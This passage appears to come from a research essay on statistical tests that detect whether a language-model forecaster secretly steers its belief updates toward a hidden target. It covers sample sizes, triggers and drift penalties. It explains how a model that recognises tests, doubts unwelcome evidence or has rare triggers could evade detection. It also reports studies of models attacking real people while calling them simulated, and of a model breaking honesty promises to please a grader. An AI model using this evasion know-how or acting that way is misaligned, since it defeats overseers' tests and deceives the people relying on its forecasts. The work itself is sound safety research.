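$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 = 21^2 = 441.$$

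Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many branches, 1,764 instead of 441. With 441 branches, the average has a margin of error of about ±0.014, so passing the test doesn't rule out a drift of 0.01 per update. Ten such drifts in the same direction would move a credence by 0.10.

This calculation assumes the researcher already suspects a particular topic. A researcher who tests many topics needs a stricter cutoff on each to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

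| Topics searched | Branches per topic | Total branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | 441 |
| 20 | about 840 | about 16,800 |
| 1,000 | about 1,350 | about 1.35 million |

Language models answer quickly enough to make even the largest of these tests possible, but writing 1.35 million realistic messages, each with a complete list of alternatives, would be harder. Trying many possible targets on a single topic likewise requires a stricter cutoff.

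### A model that recognises the test

A model with a hidden goal could behave honestly whenever it suspects a test. Separating copies of the model stops them from agreeing on a false set of answers, but copies that update honestly pass the test without any agreement.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these numbers don't show how the choices changed, or by how much. Test recognition is part of a wider problem for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder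 to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

If a model steers only in the branches it takes to be real, the average drift shrinks. If the model recognises half of the branches as tests, a drift of 0.02 becomes 0.01, and detecting it takes 1,764 branches instead of 441. If the model recognises 90% of them, the drift falls to 0.002, and detecting it takes 44,100 branches.

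A pass could be evidence for a hidden goal. In the earlier example with ordinary faults, 57.5% of predictors without goals pass. If a deceptive model takes unusual care whenever it recognises a test and passes 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio for no goals versus a hidden goal is about 0.6.

One response is to make the test resemble normal use, with real questions, real documents and the prompts customers see. The researcher can also run a recorded-sequence test on the forecasts the model gives to customers. That test depends on the model's prior being accurate, but drift that appears only outside the laboratory would be concerning.

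Another response is to keep the evidence out of the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models act on their beliefs about what their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. A capable model may disbelieve a prompt that states the grader's preferences, or recognise it as a test, so the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the preferences as established facts. They suggest the same method could help measure other tendencies that models might hide when they notice a test.

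For a branching test, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the predictor on documents in which E happened and another on documents in which it didn't. This would be expensive. Højmark and colleagues used about 10 million tokens (word fragments) of text for each side of a belief, so 441 branches would take more than 4 billion. The copies would also have different weights, so the researcher would need to fine-tune further copies on irrelevant documents to see how much fine-tuning alone changes the answers.

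### News that looks invented

A model that doubts all the news in a test leaves its average unchanged, but selective doubt is more troublesome. Suppose the predictor in the running example accepts the report of E and moves to 0.6, but goes only halfway, from 0.30 to 0.2, after the report that E didn't happen, because that report seems staged. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

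A 10% pull toward 0.9 gives the same average. The model may have discounted the second report for good reason, or because the report was unwelcome.

A model's explanation of why it failed a test doesn't settle whether it has hidden goals. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same reasoning, a researcher shouldn't discard a failed branching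 test just because the model called the evidence fake.

A better check would be to swap the formats and sources of the two reports, so that the unwelcome news appears in the form the model had accepted and the welcome news in the form it had doubted. If the model now doubts the welcome news instead, the original report of the unwelcome news probably did look staged. If it still doubts the unwelcome news, it is judging the two sides by different standards. This could still be an honest judgment that one report is less plausible, so the researcher should choose news to which the model gave roughly equal probabilities beforehand.

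Using only true news would avoid the problem, but each claim would then have only one branch, and the average over many claims would again depend on whether the model's prior was accurate.

### Triggers that never appear

A large sample helps little if the model steers only in rare circumstances. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every thousand realistic prompts and raises a credence from 0.30 to 0.90. The chance that it appears at least once in 441 branches is about 36%. If it appears once, it changes the average by only 0.0014, a tenth of the margin of error. The researcher should look at the largest individual changes as well as the average. If a credence jumped by 0.60 after unremarkable news, it would be worth running that branch again.

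No list of prompts can include every possible trigger. Højmark and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method and apply their conclusions only to the tasks they tested. An argument about training, like Bengio and colleagues', may be more valuable here because it concerns how a trigger could arise. In their design, no reward would favour a predictor that behaves well until a trigger appears. Developers who train a model by rewarding results don't have that reassurance.

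### Training the drift away

Developers may be tempted to train models on a test of updating. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a similar approach for static coherence, with a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. Developers can compute this penalty without knowing what is true. Andrews also suggests similar penalties for choices, which would be zero when some utility function, alone or combined with some prior, explains the choices.

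A model that passes has some consistent aim or belief, but the test doesn't restrict which one, and Andrews warns that the prior and the utility function "could both be terrible". Andrews also cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Bengio and colleagues' ideal training objective is much stricter because it is zero only for the posterior $P_n$, while Andrews's penalty is zero for every coherent predictor.

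A penalty on drift can also make a steering predictor harder to detect. With a 10% pull toward 0.9, the predictor in the running example answers 0.30 today and 0.36 on average later. Training can close this gap by correcting the later answers or by raising today's to 0.36. A loss like the one Kim and colleagues used would raise today's answer, because it moves early answers toward later ones. The predictor would then pass even though its later answers were as biased as before. If the penalty compared today's answer with answers ten updates later, it would push today's answer to about 0.69.

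Keeping some tests out of training protects against a model that has merely learned the format of the training questions. It doesn't help if training has turned the pull into a tilted prior, which only outcomes can expose. If the predictor now gives 0.36 to claims that come true 30% of the time, detecting the error with 80% probability takes about 460 independent claims. Collecting that many is feasible for ordinary forecasts but not for questions about severe harm.

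The same concern applies to the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues intend its training to remove inconsistencies among the predictor's answers. The better this works, the more likely the predictor is to pass with or without a hidden goal, and the weaker a pass is as evidence about whether it has one.

### Planting a target to see who finds it

The likelihood ratios above depend on guesses about how often a steering predictor would pass. He, Akke, Paleka and their colleagues couldn't measure this because they tested models whose goals, if any, they didn't know. Researchers would have to build predictors with known goals and see how often they pass.

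The study by Højmark and colleagues shows why this kind of validation matters. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). They instilled beliefs about which coding style an authority preferred and measured how much each model's code changed. Their first method, which used documents describing one authority's preference at a time, failed because the models changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

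The researchers therefore taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred one style and users the opposite, and taught another copy the reverse. On short programming tasks, this method correctly identified whether each model had learned to please the grader or users. If the researchers hadn't known the right answers, they might have trusted the first method.

They then applied the improved method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results concern actions, so they don't show whether the models would also distort their forecasts.

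A comparable study of forecasting would plant a target credence, such as 0.9 for claims that favour an invented company. Researchers could train some predictors directly on the pull formula, to test whether the statistics work on a real model. They could reward others whenever a simulated reader ended up with a credence near 0.9, leaving each predictor to find its own way there. This second group matters more, because some of its members might pull their updates while others might select evidence or start from a tilted prior. The share that the tests detected would estimate $s$, at least for goals of this kind. The controls should include predictors with ordinary faults, such as double counting or a habit of saying yes.

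The testers shouldn't know which predictors have a target, how many do, or what the topic is. They would get a fixed number of queries and then state, for each predictor, how likely it is to have a target and what the target might be. Suppose there are 20 predictors with targets and 20 controls, and the testers pass 8 of the first group and 18 of the second. The likelihood ratio for a pass is $0.90/0.40 = 2.25$ in favor of no target, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.9. A failure is six times as likely with a target as without one.

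The researchers could then train the steering predictors with a penalty on drift and give them to new testers. If the predictors pass but the simulated readers still end up near 0.9, the penalty has removed the drift without removing the goal.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Højmark and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar check for forecasting would use models that learned from user approval or engagement, where nobody intended to create a target. Even then, the study would measure how well the tests detect steering in the models the researchers built, not how often ordinary training produces predictors that steer, which is what $C_{\text{bad}}$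 and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are meant to limit.
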